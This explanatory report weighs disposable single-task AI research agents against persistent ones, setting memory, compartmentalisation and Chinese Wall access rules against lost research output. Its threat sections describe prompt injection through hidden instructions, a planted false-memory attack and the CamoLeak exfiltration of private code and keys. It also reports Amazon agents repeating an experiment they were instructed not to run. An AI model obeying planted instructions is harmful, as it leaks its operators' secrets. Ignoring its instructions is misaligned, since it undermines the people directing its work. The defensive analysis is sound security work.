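# Memoryless single-task AI research agents versus persistent ones: what the added secrecy costs in research output

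## What fresh and persistent research agents each know

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reads the results through software tools, with little human help. Leading AI companies now use such agents to build their next models, so the agents handle the companies' most valuable technical secrets. Some agents carry notes, history or a workspace from one task to the next. Others start with only the material they are given for a single task, and the laboratory discards them when the task ends. A laboratory that uses disposable agents hopes to prevent any one agent from gathering secrets that it keeps divided among its staff, but the agents may repeat work and produce weaker research.

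Agents already do much of the work, though all the figures here come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which show that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic put the share of its code written by Claude models at 90%.

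### How an agent remembers

The weights of a language model, the billions of numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed while an agent works. An agent can still pick up on Tuesday where it stopped on Monday, because the software around the model stores text and feeds it back in. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as two equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ (a message, say, or whatever a tool returned) and takes an action:

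$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its weights $\theta$, $g_t$ stands for its current goals, and $R(M_t, x_t)$ is the part of the memory $M_t$ that the software looks up for this input. Then the memory changes:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what came back from the action and $r_t$ is a score, if there is one. The weights $\theta$ carry no time index. Whatever the agent picks up along the way sits in $M$. The update $U$ does more than add lines to a log: in a well-designed system, Du notes, it also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

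A *fresh instance* is an agent that starts with only the material for the present task in its $M$, which the laboratory discards when the task ends. A *persistent agent* starts its next task with the $M$ left over from the last one. Du illustrates the difference with a debugging assistant on a large code base. Without memory, it works out the folder layout again every Monday, rereads the same introductory file, and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A record that somebody tried something and it failed, as with that fix, is a *negative result*. Negative results are easy to lose because finished code usually shows only what worked.

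In practice, $M$ is spread over several places. The most immediate is the *context window*, the text that the model can take into account at one time. When the history outgrows it, the software drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Repeated summarizing loses rare details. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round of compression but tends to vanish by the third. Fresh instances have context windows too, and a single task can involve a lot of reading. The "research intern" that OpenAI claimed to have reached in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), handles well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

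Notes and files last longer. Coding agents commonly read a file of standing instructions when they start, and some write their own. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how Anthropic's coding tool keeps notes on the patterns, corrections and preferences it encounters while working. Corrections are a large part of what such notes can preserve. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September post involved at least one human intervention. A fresh instance starts the next task without whatever the researcher typed. The great advantage of a notes file is that people can read and correct it. The same readability makes it convenient to steal, because it is a short, plain-language summary of what the agent has learned.

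A searchable store can hold far more than a context window. The usual design turns each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the ones nearest to the query. Keyword search often runs beside it, because finding an error code or file name requires an exact match. The store may contain the agent's own past work or everybody's documents. A store of everybody's documents gives even a new agent wide knowledge from the start, without any memory of its own.

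The last place is the weights, $\theta$. A laboratory may train its next model on internal code, documents or the transcripts of earlier agents. Every instance of the new model, including fresh ones, then starts with some of what that text contained, and clearing $M$ does not remove it.

An agent that saves its state so that it can resume after a crash still counts as fresh if the laboratory deletes that state at the end of the task. But AAIF points out that deleting a conversation leaves behind any summary, cache or shared memory that software derived from it. And if the working folder survives and the next instance opens it, the agent is persistent, whatever the laboratory calls it.

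### What the laboratory wants to keep apart

The secrets are mostly *algorithmic insights*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers out of it. The definition excludes model weights, which are a discrete digital file that a company can lock up on guarded servers. An insight, by contrast, exists in code, documents, chat and people's heads at the same time. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, and an idea that short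 would also fit into one line of an agent's notes.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year, according to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Gains this large give companies reason to keep their methods secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up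 risked giving others a roadmap.

Organisations divide secrets of this sort into *compartments*, each open only to listed people or, now, listed agents. Under the *need-to-know* rule, a person or agent gets access only to what the current task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights, and their five security levels apply it with increasing strictness. One aim is to reduce the number of individuals with complete knowledge. Agents complicate this because somebody has to decide what each one can access, and about 30,000 were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to company figures reported in Mint.

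An *aggregation channel* is any route by which pieces of information from separate compartments can come together in one place, such as a shared notes file, a search index over every team's documents, or a training run on all of them. The pieces may be whole secrets or scraps that nobody thought worth protecting. *Mosaic inference* is working out a withheld secret from pieces that each reveal little.

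An invented example shows how two ordinary facts could reveal a training method. The operations staff can see from the machine schedule that a large training run pauses every few days while a small model uses the same machines for an hour. The finance staff can see from the storage bill that the folder of training text for that run shrinks a little after every pause. Neither fact is interesting alone, because small models run tests all the time and folders shrink whenever somebody clears out duplicates. But someone who compared the dates could infer that the small model is probably grading the training text during the run and that the laboratory is throwing out whatever gets low grades. A competitor could start trying that method next week.

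### How long the memory lasts and how widely the agent reads

People who argue about disposable agents tend to conflate *memory lifetime* with *scope*. Memory lifetime determines when $M$ returns to its starting state. Scope is the range of documents, code, logs and tools that an agent may read during a task, which limits what can appear in $x_t$ and $o_t$. A laboratory can set the two independently, which gives four kinds of agent.

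Suppose an engineer wants a data-loading function to run faster. She gives a fresh, narrowly scoped agent the function, its tests and a timing script. The agent returns a patch, and the laboratory deletes the rest. The agent never had a way to find out what the data were for.

Suppose a training run crashed overnight and nobody knows why. A fresh agent with broad scope reads the run's logs, a week of code changes from four teams, the machines' status records and the chat channel where people complained. For an hour, it has material from several compartments in one context window. The laboratory then discards the agent, but its diagnosis stays in the ticket for others to read. Agents already do this general kind of troubleshooting routinely. OpenAI says its staff report that coding agents excel at it, and one team there has stopped holding the sessions where researchers used to bring such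 problems to colleagues.

A persistent agent with narrow scope could spend three months tuning one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It can open only that project's folder. Its notes list every setting it has tried, including failures, so it knows one secret very thoroughly but has little other information to connect it with.

The persistent agent with broad scope helps steer a whole research programme. Each week it reads new results from all the teams, checks them against its record of what failed and why, and proposes the next experiments. It has the best chance of noticing that a trick one team gave up on would solve another team's problem. It also has the notes an intruder would most like to read. This is probably the least developed of the four uses, at least at OpenAI, where high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote as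 of August 2026.

Most of the debate compares an agent assigned a data-loading function with one assigned a research programme. This comparison settles little because the two agents differ in both memory and scope. If a laboratory replaces the second with the first and output falls, the cause may be the lost notes or the loss of access to folders. Any gain in secrecy might likewise come entirely from the narrower scope. The clean test for memory is a *memory ablation*, an experiment that removes an agent's memory, holds everything else fixed (including scope) and measures the change in results.

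### How secrets get out

An outsider can take over the agent or break into its store. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so an attacker can take over an agent without a stolen password by hiding instructions in a web page or code package that the agent later opens. AAIF describes research by Pulipaka and colleagues on a slow version of this attack, in which the planted text leads an assistant to save a false memory that lies dormant and affects later conversations. An intruder who controls a fresh instance gets whatever that instance can read until the task ends, while one who controls a persistent agent also gets the backlog.

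Secrets can leak within a company, without any outsider, if employees can ask an agent for information they aren't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access to a code base might reveal compartmented information to users who lack permission to view it. If an agent reads with its own broad access and answers anybody, everyone who can question it effectively has that access too. For example, an engineer who innocently asks why a new model is slow to load could get an answer that draws on another team's design notes. The RAND warning rests on expert judgement and on concern among security staff at the leading companies, so it is evidence that such leaks are plausible, but it doesn't establish how often they have happened.

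The agent can also infer a secret and repeat it without an attacker or an improper question. In the earlier example of the schedule and the storage bill, suppose someone in finance asks an agent that is allowed to read both for a forecast of next quarter's storage costs. The agent notices the pattern and attributes the expected drop to "the filtering passes during training", and the forecast goes out to a supplier. A check on file access would find nothing wrong, because the agent had permission to open every document it used.

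## The case for a fresh, narrowly scoped agent for each task

The agent that mentioned "the filtering passes during training" in a storage forecast had read both the storage bill and the machine schedule. If the laboratory had started a new agent and given it only the bills, it would have had no schedule to compare them with. Its forecast might have been slightly worse, but it couldn't have explained the pattern to a supplier. The security case for disposable agents extends this reasoning to research in general. The most valuable secrets are small enough to leak almost anywhere, an agent that serves many teams gathers more of them than any employee holds, and information the laboratory has deleted can't be stolen later. Only the point about deletion is purely about how long an agent lives.

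### Small secrets and many readers

Model weights are too large to steal by most methods of spying on an office. Insights can slip out in a phone call, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat even a camera pointed at a whiteboard as a serious threat to them. They also see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory can't assume that its best ideas are large enough to be hard to steal.

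*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares AI laboratories to quantitative trading firms, where insiders told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out the firm's advantage. Those firms still keep their secrets. Aschenbrenner thought AI laboratories could too, because probably only dozens of people at each need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough. He gave no count to support this estimate, and he was writing before agents did much of the research. The tens of thousands of agents now at work in Anthropic don't gossip or leave for a rival, but they write all day, and every patch, ticket and answer could contain an insight. If a laboratory lets each agent read the whole code base by default, limiting human access to dozens of people achieves much less.

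The RAND study puts compartments at the centre of insight security. An agent that keeps notes for every team undermines them, because it stores insights in another place and has access to every team's insights. The study's catalogue of attacks includes "autocomplete and code assistant leakage", in which an internal AI tool may give a user another team's algorithms by accident, or an attacker with access to the tool can try to extract them.

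The study's example of a deliberate attack is CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. An attacker could use hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal source code and secrets from a victim's private repositories, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service. CamoLeak is a much stronger argument for limiting an agent's access than for erasing its memory. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it, the attack did not depend on anything the assistant had picked up in earlier sessions, so it would have worked just as well on a new assistant with the same access. Restarting the assistant also does not help if the company has trained it on restricted code.

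Fresh instances do better where information has to pass from one team to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. With formal compartments, someone with access to the recipe writes her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a logged channel. An intruder in Dr. Chen's systems would then find only the summary.

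Suppose both teams use the same persistent agent. It has been helping to tune the recipe since spring, and on Monday Dr. Chen asks it which data to buy next. It can answer very well because it knows the recipe, but nobody has decided how much of the recipe the answer may contain. With fresh instances, the laboratory can copy the human arrangement. One agent reads the recipe and drafts the summary, and a second agent works for Dr. Chen with only the summary. Splitting the job this way lets a person with access check the draft before the second agent receives it.

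The shared agent would also interfere with alarms meant to catch insiders. The RAND study recommends software that detects repeated copying from several compartments into a single destination, the pattern an insider collecting secrets would produce. A persistent agent that works for every team produces the same pattern in its ordinary work. Security staff would have to exempt the agent from the alarm, and the exemption would also cover anyone who had taken control of it.

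A laboratory can delete what an agent learned on a task, which it can't do with an employee who leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate threat, partly because they may not realise that what they know is proprietary. Confidentiality agreements can only discourage them from talking. For data, the study recommends that working copies expire automatically and that build systems assemble the sensitive parts of a job only when it runs, then remove them or restrict access. An agent can therefore launch a training run without reading the complete recipe that the run needs. Any notes the agent keeps are a spare copy of what it learned, and organisations tend to guard spare copies less well than the originals. Such copies played a part in breaches at Uber and Heathrow Airport.

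### The high-water mark

Engineers faced a similar problem on shared military computers in the 1960s. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), described a machine that ran programs for many users with different clearances. A program might open a secret file and an ordinary one and then create a third. To decide how to classify the third file, ADEPT-50 kept a running record of everything the user's session, or job, had opened:

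$$A_h(e) = \max\big(A_h(e-1),\ A_f\big), \qquad C_h(e) = C_h(e-1) \cup C_f$$

Here $e$ is the number of files opened so far, $A_f$ is the classification of the newest one (from unclassified to top secret) and $C_f$ is its set of compartments. $A_h$ is the highest classification of any file the job has opened, and $C_h$ is the set of all their compartments. Any file the job created was labeled with both. Weissman called the pair the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. The mark could rise during a job but never fall, and every new job began at the lowest classification with no compartments.

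If an agent takes the place of the job and reads the optimiser compartment on Monday and the data-filtering compartment on Tuesday, it carries both labels on Wednesday, even if Wednesday's task involves neither. ADEPT-50 used the mark only to label new files. A later military model, by Bell and LaPadula, also restricts where a program may write. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) summarises that rule as requiring the label on the output to cover the labels on all the inputs.

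If a laboratory combines the high-water mark with that restriction, a long-lived agent can write to fewer and fewer places. Once it has read from eight compartments, it may write only where every reader has clearance for all eight. Some readers of the data-loading team's repository lack that clearance, so the agent can't deliver the patch the team asked for. The laboratory can grant exceptions, which will soon become routine, or retire the agent and start another with an empty label.

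Resetting an agent protects secrets only if the files it leaves behind are labelled correctly. Suppose a fresh agent reads the optimiser compartment, writes a summary of the settings to a shared folder, and is then shut down. If the summary has the optimiser label, the next agent to open it takes on that label, as if it had read the original. Without the label, that agent learns the secret but is still recorded as having read nothing. After a month of unlabelled summaries, every agent's record would be clean, but the shared folder would contain roughly what a persistent agent's notes would have contained.

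When an agent $a$ with label $L(a)$ writes a file $f$, the file's label must satisfy $L(f) \supseteq L(a)$. An agent $b$ that later reads the file must change its own label from $L(b)$ to $L(b) \cup L(f)$. Resetting $a$ empties $L(a)$, which is safe only if $L(f)$ already contains everything $L(a)$ held before the reset.

The RAND study proposes that the operating system do this labelling at the stricter security levels. The system would tag copies, exports and intermediate files that come from a sensitive original, and block them from unapproved destinations unless somebody logs an exemption. Agents make this harder because the operating system can record that an agent opened a file, but not whether the file influenced a given sentence of the agent's answer. The cautious policy is to give everything the agent writes the labels of everything it has read, as ADEPT-50 did.

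Weissman found that this policy rarely classified files too low but tended to classify files created late in a job too high, which is a practical argument for short jobs. A fresh agent that has read only the optimiser compartment produces a patch with only the optimiser label, so everyone on the optimiser team can use it. The same patch from an agent that has been running for six months might carry eight labels, seven of them irrelevant, and somebody with all eight clearances would have to review it before the team could use it.

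ADEPT-50 also had to keep new programs from reading data that finished programs had left in storage. It wiped each page of main memory before giving it to another program. The disks were too large to wipe without slowing the machine badly, so the system left old data on them and stopped each new program from reading past the end of what it had written itself. A laboratory that removes an agent's folder from a directory without erasing the contents relies on a similar barrier, and anyone who gets around the file system may still find the agent's notes.

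### The Chinese Wall

Labeling compartments individually does little to protect the machine schedule and the storage bill, which are dangerous only together. The Chinese Wall model, which Brewer and Nash took from financial firms, deals with such combinations. At those firms, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not see a rival's, but she may still see a bank's.

They group each client's files into a dataset, and the datasets of competing clients into a conflict class. The analyst may open a new document $r$ only if, for every document $c$ she has already read,

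$$x_c \neq x_r \quad \text{or} \quad y_c = y_r$$

where $x$ is the conflict class and $y$ the dataset. Everything she has read must come either from a different class or from the same dataset as the new document. Her first choice is free. If it is oil company A, she can never open oil company B, and if it is B, she can never open A.

A laboratory could put the machine schedule and the storage bills in one conflict class, so that an agent that had read the bills could not open the schedule, even though neither is secret by itself. But somebody has to spot the dangerous pair in advance. A hundred datasets make 4,950 pairs, and some secrets will be revealed only by combining three or more datasets.

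This rule limits a persistent agent to one dataset in each class for as long as it exists, and it limits the agent's writing even more. Brewer and Nash noticed that two analysts could defeat the wall between them if one copied information from oil company A's files into a bank's file, where a colleague advising oil company B could read it. They therefore bar an analyst from writing to one client's dataset if she can read another client's unsanitised information. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, observes that a user can then get write access to only one object, and only early on. That is nearly unworkable for a person over a whole career. A fresh agent that reads one dataset, writes its result there and stops never runs into the problem.

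Using fresh agents also largely removes the problem of staffing. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are datasets in its largest conflict class, so five competing car makers require five analysts. If one falls ill, a manager has to know what a colleague has already read before reassigning them. A laboratory can start a fifth agent with some computing time, and it knows that the agent has no reading history. The ease of following conflict rules this way is probably the best technical argument for fresh instances.

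But the rules have to apply to the people who use the agents. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each program that a user runs as a separate reader, because the user could then open two competing datasets by running two programs. A researcher can do the same with two fresh agents by asking one to summarise the storage bills and the other to summarise the schedule. Neither agent has access to both sources, but she reads both summaries. If she pastes them into the instructions for a third agent, that agent has them too.

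Sandhu writes in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that the policy requires "some kind of dynamic labelling". An agent that lasts an hour can't carry its access history beyond that hour, so the laboratory has to attach the history to the person who made the request and to the files the agent produced. Otherwise the laboratory will enforce the policy on thousands of agents but not on the people who talk to them.

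As the one deliberate exception to their rules, Brewer and Nash let anybody read sanitised information, which disguises the client it came from. Dr. Chen's summary of the training recipe is similar. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitisation can work and set aside the possibility that somebody could infer the original from the disguised version. That simplification was reasonable in a paper about access rules. It is riskier when the readers are language models that can compare many summaries in an afternoon, and resetting the agent doesn't make a bad summary safer.

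### How many compartments an agent touches

A short calculation shows how quickly a shared agent accumulates exposure. Suppose a laboratory has $K$ compartments, each task requires exactly one of them, and every compartment is equally likely each time. A single task misses a particular compartment with probability $1 - 1/K$, so $n$ independent tasks all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/K)^n$. The expected number of compartments that a persistent agent has touched after $n$ tasks is therefore

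$$K\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

With ten compartments, a persistent agent has touched about 4.1 of them after five tasks, 6.5 after ten and 8.8 after twenty. A fresh instance has touched one, no matter how many tasks other instances did before it.

This argument for resets is weaker when the persistent agent works in only one compartment. Whether it has done twenty tasks or two thousand, that agent has touched one compartment, the same number as a fresh, narrowly scoped agent. A fresh agent with broad scope can touch more compartments than either on its first day, for example if it has to read four of them to find out why a training run crashed.

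| Agent doing the twentieth task | Compartments it has touched, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Fresh, one compartment per task | 1 |
| Persistent, always the same compartment | 1 |
| Fresh, four compartments per task | 4 |
| Persistent, a random compartment for each task | about 8.8 |

The figure of 8.8 applies only to an agent that both moves between compartments and keeps its memory. A laboratory can reduce the figure to 1 by preventing either. An agent confined to one compartment can still keep its notes, so the calculation supports narrowing an agent's scope more than shortening its life.

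Assuming equal odds also probably makes the persistent agent look worse than it would in practice, because most agents would have a main job. If nine tasks in ten came from one home compartment and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine compartments, the agent would have worked in about 2.8 compartments after twenty tasks. It also wouldn't have retained everything it saw, because summaries lose detail. A secret as bulky as a training pipeline is unlikely to survive in a few lines of notes, but a compact insight might.

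### What a short life adds inside one compartment

Defenders of fresh instances can reply that counting compartments ignores how much an intruder finds in each one. The same formula can be applied to the documents within a compartment. If a project folder holds 200 documents and each task requires a random ten, a fresh instance will have used ten, while a persistent agent that never leaves the folder will have used about 128 after twenty tasks. Both agents score 1 in the table.

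The notes may also be more useful to a thief than the documents they are based on. A thief with only the documents of the optimiser project would have to work out which of them mattered and rerun experiments that the company already knows are useless. The notes of the agent that spent three months on the project would let the thief skip most of that work.

This reply is good, but it assumes that the fresh agent can open only the ten documents for its task. If it can open the whole folder, an intruder who takes control of it can have it read the other 190 as well, and misses only the digest and the list of failures that a persistent agent would have built up. The agent's short life also limits how long the intrusion lasts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that administrators get special access only for a stated job and lose it automatically after a set period. A laboratory can give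 a fresh agent credentials on the same terms, so that somebody who hijacks it during one task has to break in again for the next.

Deleting an agent's memory after each task also makes it harder for planted instructions to last. The false-memory attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied needs a memory that outlasts the conversation. Without one, the attacker has to reach every new instance separately. Narrow scope alone doesn't provide this benefit, because a persistent agent confined to one compartment can still save a malicious note and follow it for months.

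An attacker can sometimes reach every instance despite the reset. The planted text may be in a code package that all of them open, or a hijacked instance may write it into a file that the next one reads. Secrecy labels don't help detect it, because they record which compartments a file draws on, not whether its contents can be trusted. The laboratory gets the full benefit of the reset only if it also checks what each agent passes on.

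A laboratory might not need to run every agent this way. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, said that the strictest protection for model weights would affect only small groups, since most of a laboratory's work doesn't require direct access to the full weights of its best model. Access to insights is harder to restrict, because engineers all over the company work in code that contains them. Still, a narrow brief hinders some tasks much more than others. An agent needs very little information to speed up a data-loading function, but what it needs to explain a crashed training run may not be clear until it has read the logs.

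## The case for persistent agents with broad context

A narrow brief can easily fail on a task like the crashed training run. If an engineer gives a fresh agent only the run's logs, and the cause is another team's change to the storage software, the agent will find nothing or settle on the wrong explanation. Supporters of persistent agents think much of the most valuable research is like this. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post about agents that search the web and company files, describes research as open-ended work in which each discovery changes what to look for next. A laboratory would need to know much of the answer to write a narrow brief for such work, so the alternative is a persistent agent that reads across teams.

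### What a reset loses

A new agent has to learn about a project before it can do useful work on it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had sixteen of Anthropic's agents write a C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Each session began in a clean software environment with no context, and Carlini found that the agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects. Agents have to repeat this work after every restart, and it tends to take longer as the project grows because there is more code to learn. They can't safely skip any of the reading, since they don't yet know which parts matter.

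The agent may also repeat old failures. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon ran more than 220 experiments on two book-recommendation systems. An agent changed the training code or its settings, ran the experiment and kept the change if the score improved. On one system, agents made at least six attempts at training for 100 passes through the data, and each time the model fitted its training examples too closely. Chandran and colleagues blame the limited context window, the lack of a lasting memory of negative results, and the agents' habit of arguing that circumstances were different this time.

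Ideas that fail have usually seemed reasonable enough to try. Fresh instances of one model share the same weights, so when they see the same code, they are likely to think of the same ideas, including those that have already failed. But the Amazon case also shows the limits of memory. The agents had instructions not to test 100 passes again because it caused overfitting, and they tested it anyway.

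A series of failures can also produce a finding. On the same Amazon system, none of more than 150 experiments met all three of the researchers' criteria for a usable result. The researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted, and a person designed a fix outside the model. An agent that ran only one of these experiments would have seen a single near miss and probably suggested another experiment.

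Agents working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. When Carlini's agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. They made progress again only after he built a test that let them work on different files. He also found that agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Anthropic had similar trouble with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Preventing this requires broader scope, so that each agent can see what the others are doing. Longer memory alone wouldn't be enough, because persistent agents with private notes could collide just as easily.

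Judgement about what is promising is harder to pass on, because much of it never appears in any single record. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. Each correction concerns one date, but together they reveal a preference. Similarly, an agent that has seen forty small changes to a setting achieve nothing may try something else, even though none of the forty records contains advice to stop.

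Something similar happened at Amazon, where the agent working on the more expensive system kept recombining compressed data about each book, for smaller and smaller gains. A second agent, which received the history whenever progress stalled, said the problem was the input data and suggested describing each book by what customers bought alongside it. Over the next three experiments, the share of test purchases that appeared among the system's top six recommendations rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. There was no control group, so the first agent might eventually have made the same gain without help. A fresh agent could have given the same advice, but only if someone had shown it the history.

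Agents that each see one part of a problem can also miss connections between the parts. The Amazon system had data on joint purchases for only about 17% of books, and the engineers' hand-built version left out the rest. An agent working on an unrelated change noticed the gap and, without being asked, proposed placing the missing books by their text. Coverage grew 5.8 times in a single experiment. Chandran and colleagues say the agent could see the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data pipeline, and that otherwise it would have kept improving the 17% indefinitely.

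Under a strict need-to-know rule, an agent testing that change would probably not have had those statistics. The example is strong evidence for broad scope but provides little evidence about memory, because the agent noticed the gap and fixed it within one experiment. It also shows why secrecy and discovery are hard to separate. Any of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred datasets could leak a secret, but could also let one team's result solve another team's problem. An agent that works out a secret from the machine schedule and the storage bill is combining separate facts to find an explanation, as a good researcher does with two puzzling results.

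### What restarts cost

A simple model covers the first two losses, orientation and repeated failures. Suppose a project needs $W$ hours of useful work, divided into $n$ tasks. Each fresh agent spends $s$ hours finding its bearings, and with probability $q$ it repeats a known failure that wastes $f$ hours. The expected total is

$$W + n(s + qf)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 100 hours of useful work, split into 25 tasks, and that each task takes 15 minutes to start and has a 30% chance of repeating an earlier failure. If a repeated failure takes one hour, the project wastes $25 \times (0.25 + 0.3 \times 1) = 13.75$ hours, or about 14% of the useful work. If it takes 15 hours, the waste is $25 \times (0.25 + 0.3 \times 15) = 118.75$ hours, or about 119%, and the project takes more than twice as long.

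Fifteen hours is a realistic length for some experiments, since each one on Amazon's more expensive system took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. The tasks in the model average four hours of useful work, so the expensive case describes an agent that changes a few lines and then runs an experiment overnight. Most of the 119% would be machine time, which matters a great deal to a laboratory short of computing power and less to one with idle machines.

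Starting up wastes 6.25 hours in both cases. That is nearly half the wasted time when failed experiments are short and about 5% when they are long, so for long experiments, reading faster helps much less than knowing what has already failed.

Notes can supply that knowledge, but agents need time to read them. Suppose reading them adds another 15 minutes to each start and cuts the chance of repeating a failure from 30% to 5%.

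| Cost of a repeated failure | Hours wasted without notes | Hours wasted with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| 15 hours | 118.75 | 31.25 |

When each failure takes an hour, the notes save exactly as much time as they take to read. In general, notes save time overall when the drop in $q$, multiplied by $f$, is greater than the extra reading time. A laboratory could therefore discard notes from quick experiments without losing much time, but not notes from long ones.

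The formula simplifies in ways that favour persistent agents. It compares fresh agents with an ideal agent that never repeats a failure, but at Amazon about five of the sixty-odd expensive experiments repeated failures that were already in the agents' own records. It also keeps $q$ constant, although agents have no earlier failures to repeat on the first task and many by the last.

Other omissions make fresh agents look better than they are. The formula leaves out work that simultaneous agents duplicate and any difference between the results that the two kinds of agent reach. If fresh agents missed one idea that would have cut the useful work from 100 hours to 60, they would spend 40 extra hours, almost three times the hours wasted in the low-waste case. Supporters of persistent agents put great weight on missed ideas, but these are also the hardest loss to demonstrate, because an idea that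 no agent had doesn't appear in any log.

### What agent developers build

Companies that build agents have spent much of the past two years trying to make them remember earlier work. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" and called this the core challenge of long-running agents. To address it, Anthropic had one agent set up the project and later agents advance it a step at a time, each leaving files for the next. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan to memory before it starts, because the software cuts off the context window beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After an error, the agent resumes where it stopped, because restarts are expensive.

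Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews many past sessions and reorganises the agents' memory. Anthropic says this can reveal patterns that no single agent could see, such as recurring mistakes or methods that several agents settled on independently. Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal drafting, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. A rate can't exceed 100%, so Harvey's agents must have completed at most about one task in six before. The figure comes from a product announcement and is weak evidence about agents that already work well.

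OpenAI's developers make a similar case for wide access. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions using 70,000 datasets, the company's code, and its internal chat and documents. In their example, the agent was still working on a question about daily users after 22 minutes without memory, but took 1 minute 22 seconds with it. The timing comes from one question, chosen by the people who built the system, and is less persuasive than their explanation for it. The agent's memory holds corrections that are hard to infer from anything else, such as the exact string that identifies the users in a particular experiment.

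Wide access also lets the agent explain results that would be hard to explain from one source. When an employee asked why use of a feature had dipped in December, the agent traced the apparent drop to a logging fault that began in November. VentureBeat reports that a senior leader can combine sales, engineering and product data in a single query. Tang said the developers introduced the agent department by department, with separate memory for each, but "at some point it's all in the same database."

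The agent doesn't give everyone that view, however. Xu and colleagues say it can query only the tables that the person asking already has permission to use. The company's leaders can therefore get broad context from it while everyone else gets much narrower context.

These posts are good evidence of what developers find useful in daily work but weaker evidence about frontier research, because the tasks are mostly coding and data analysis, and Anthropic sells the memory features it recommends. The companies also reset agents when it helps. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic's engineers added resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, and warns that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve.

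### Wartime secrecy orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) offers a rare measurement of what happens when human inventors can't see each other's work. It studies patent applications that the United States made secret during the Second World War. From July 1940, the patent office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent for as long as the order lasted. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted most of those still in force on 30 November 1945.

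Gross measured the gap in later citations between secret patents and others from the same field and year, then checked whether that gap changed with the length of secrecy. The length depended on the filing date. An invention filed in 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 stayed hidden for a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials picked the more important inventions to keep secret.

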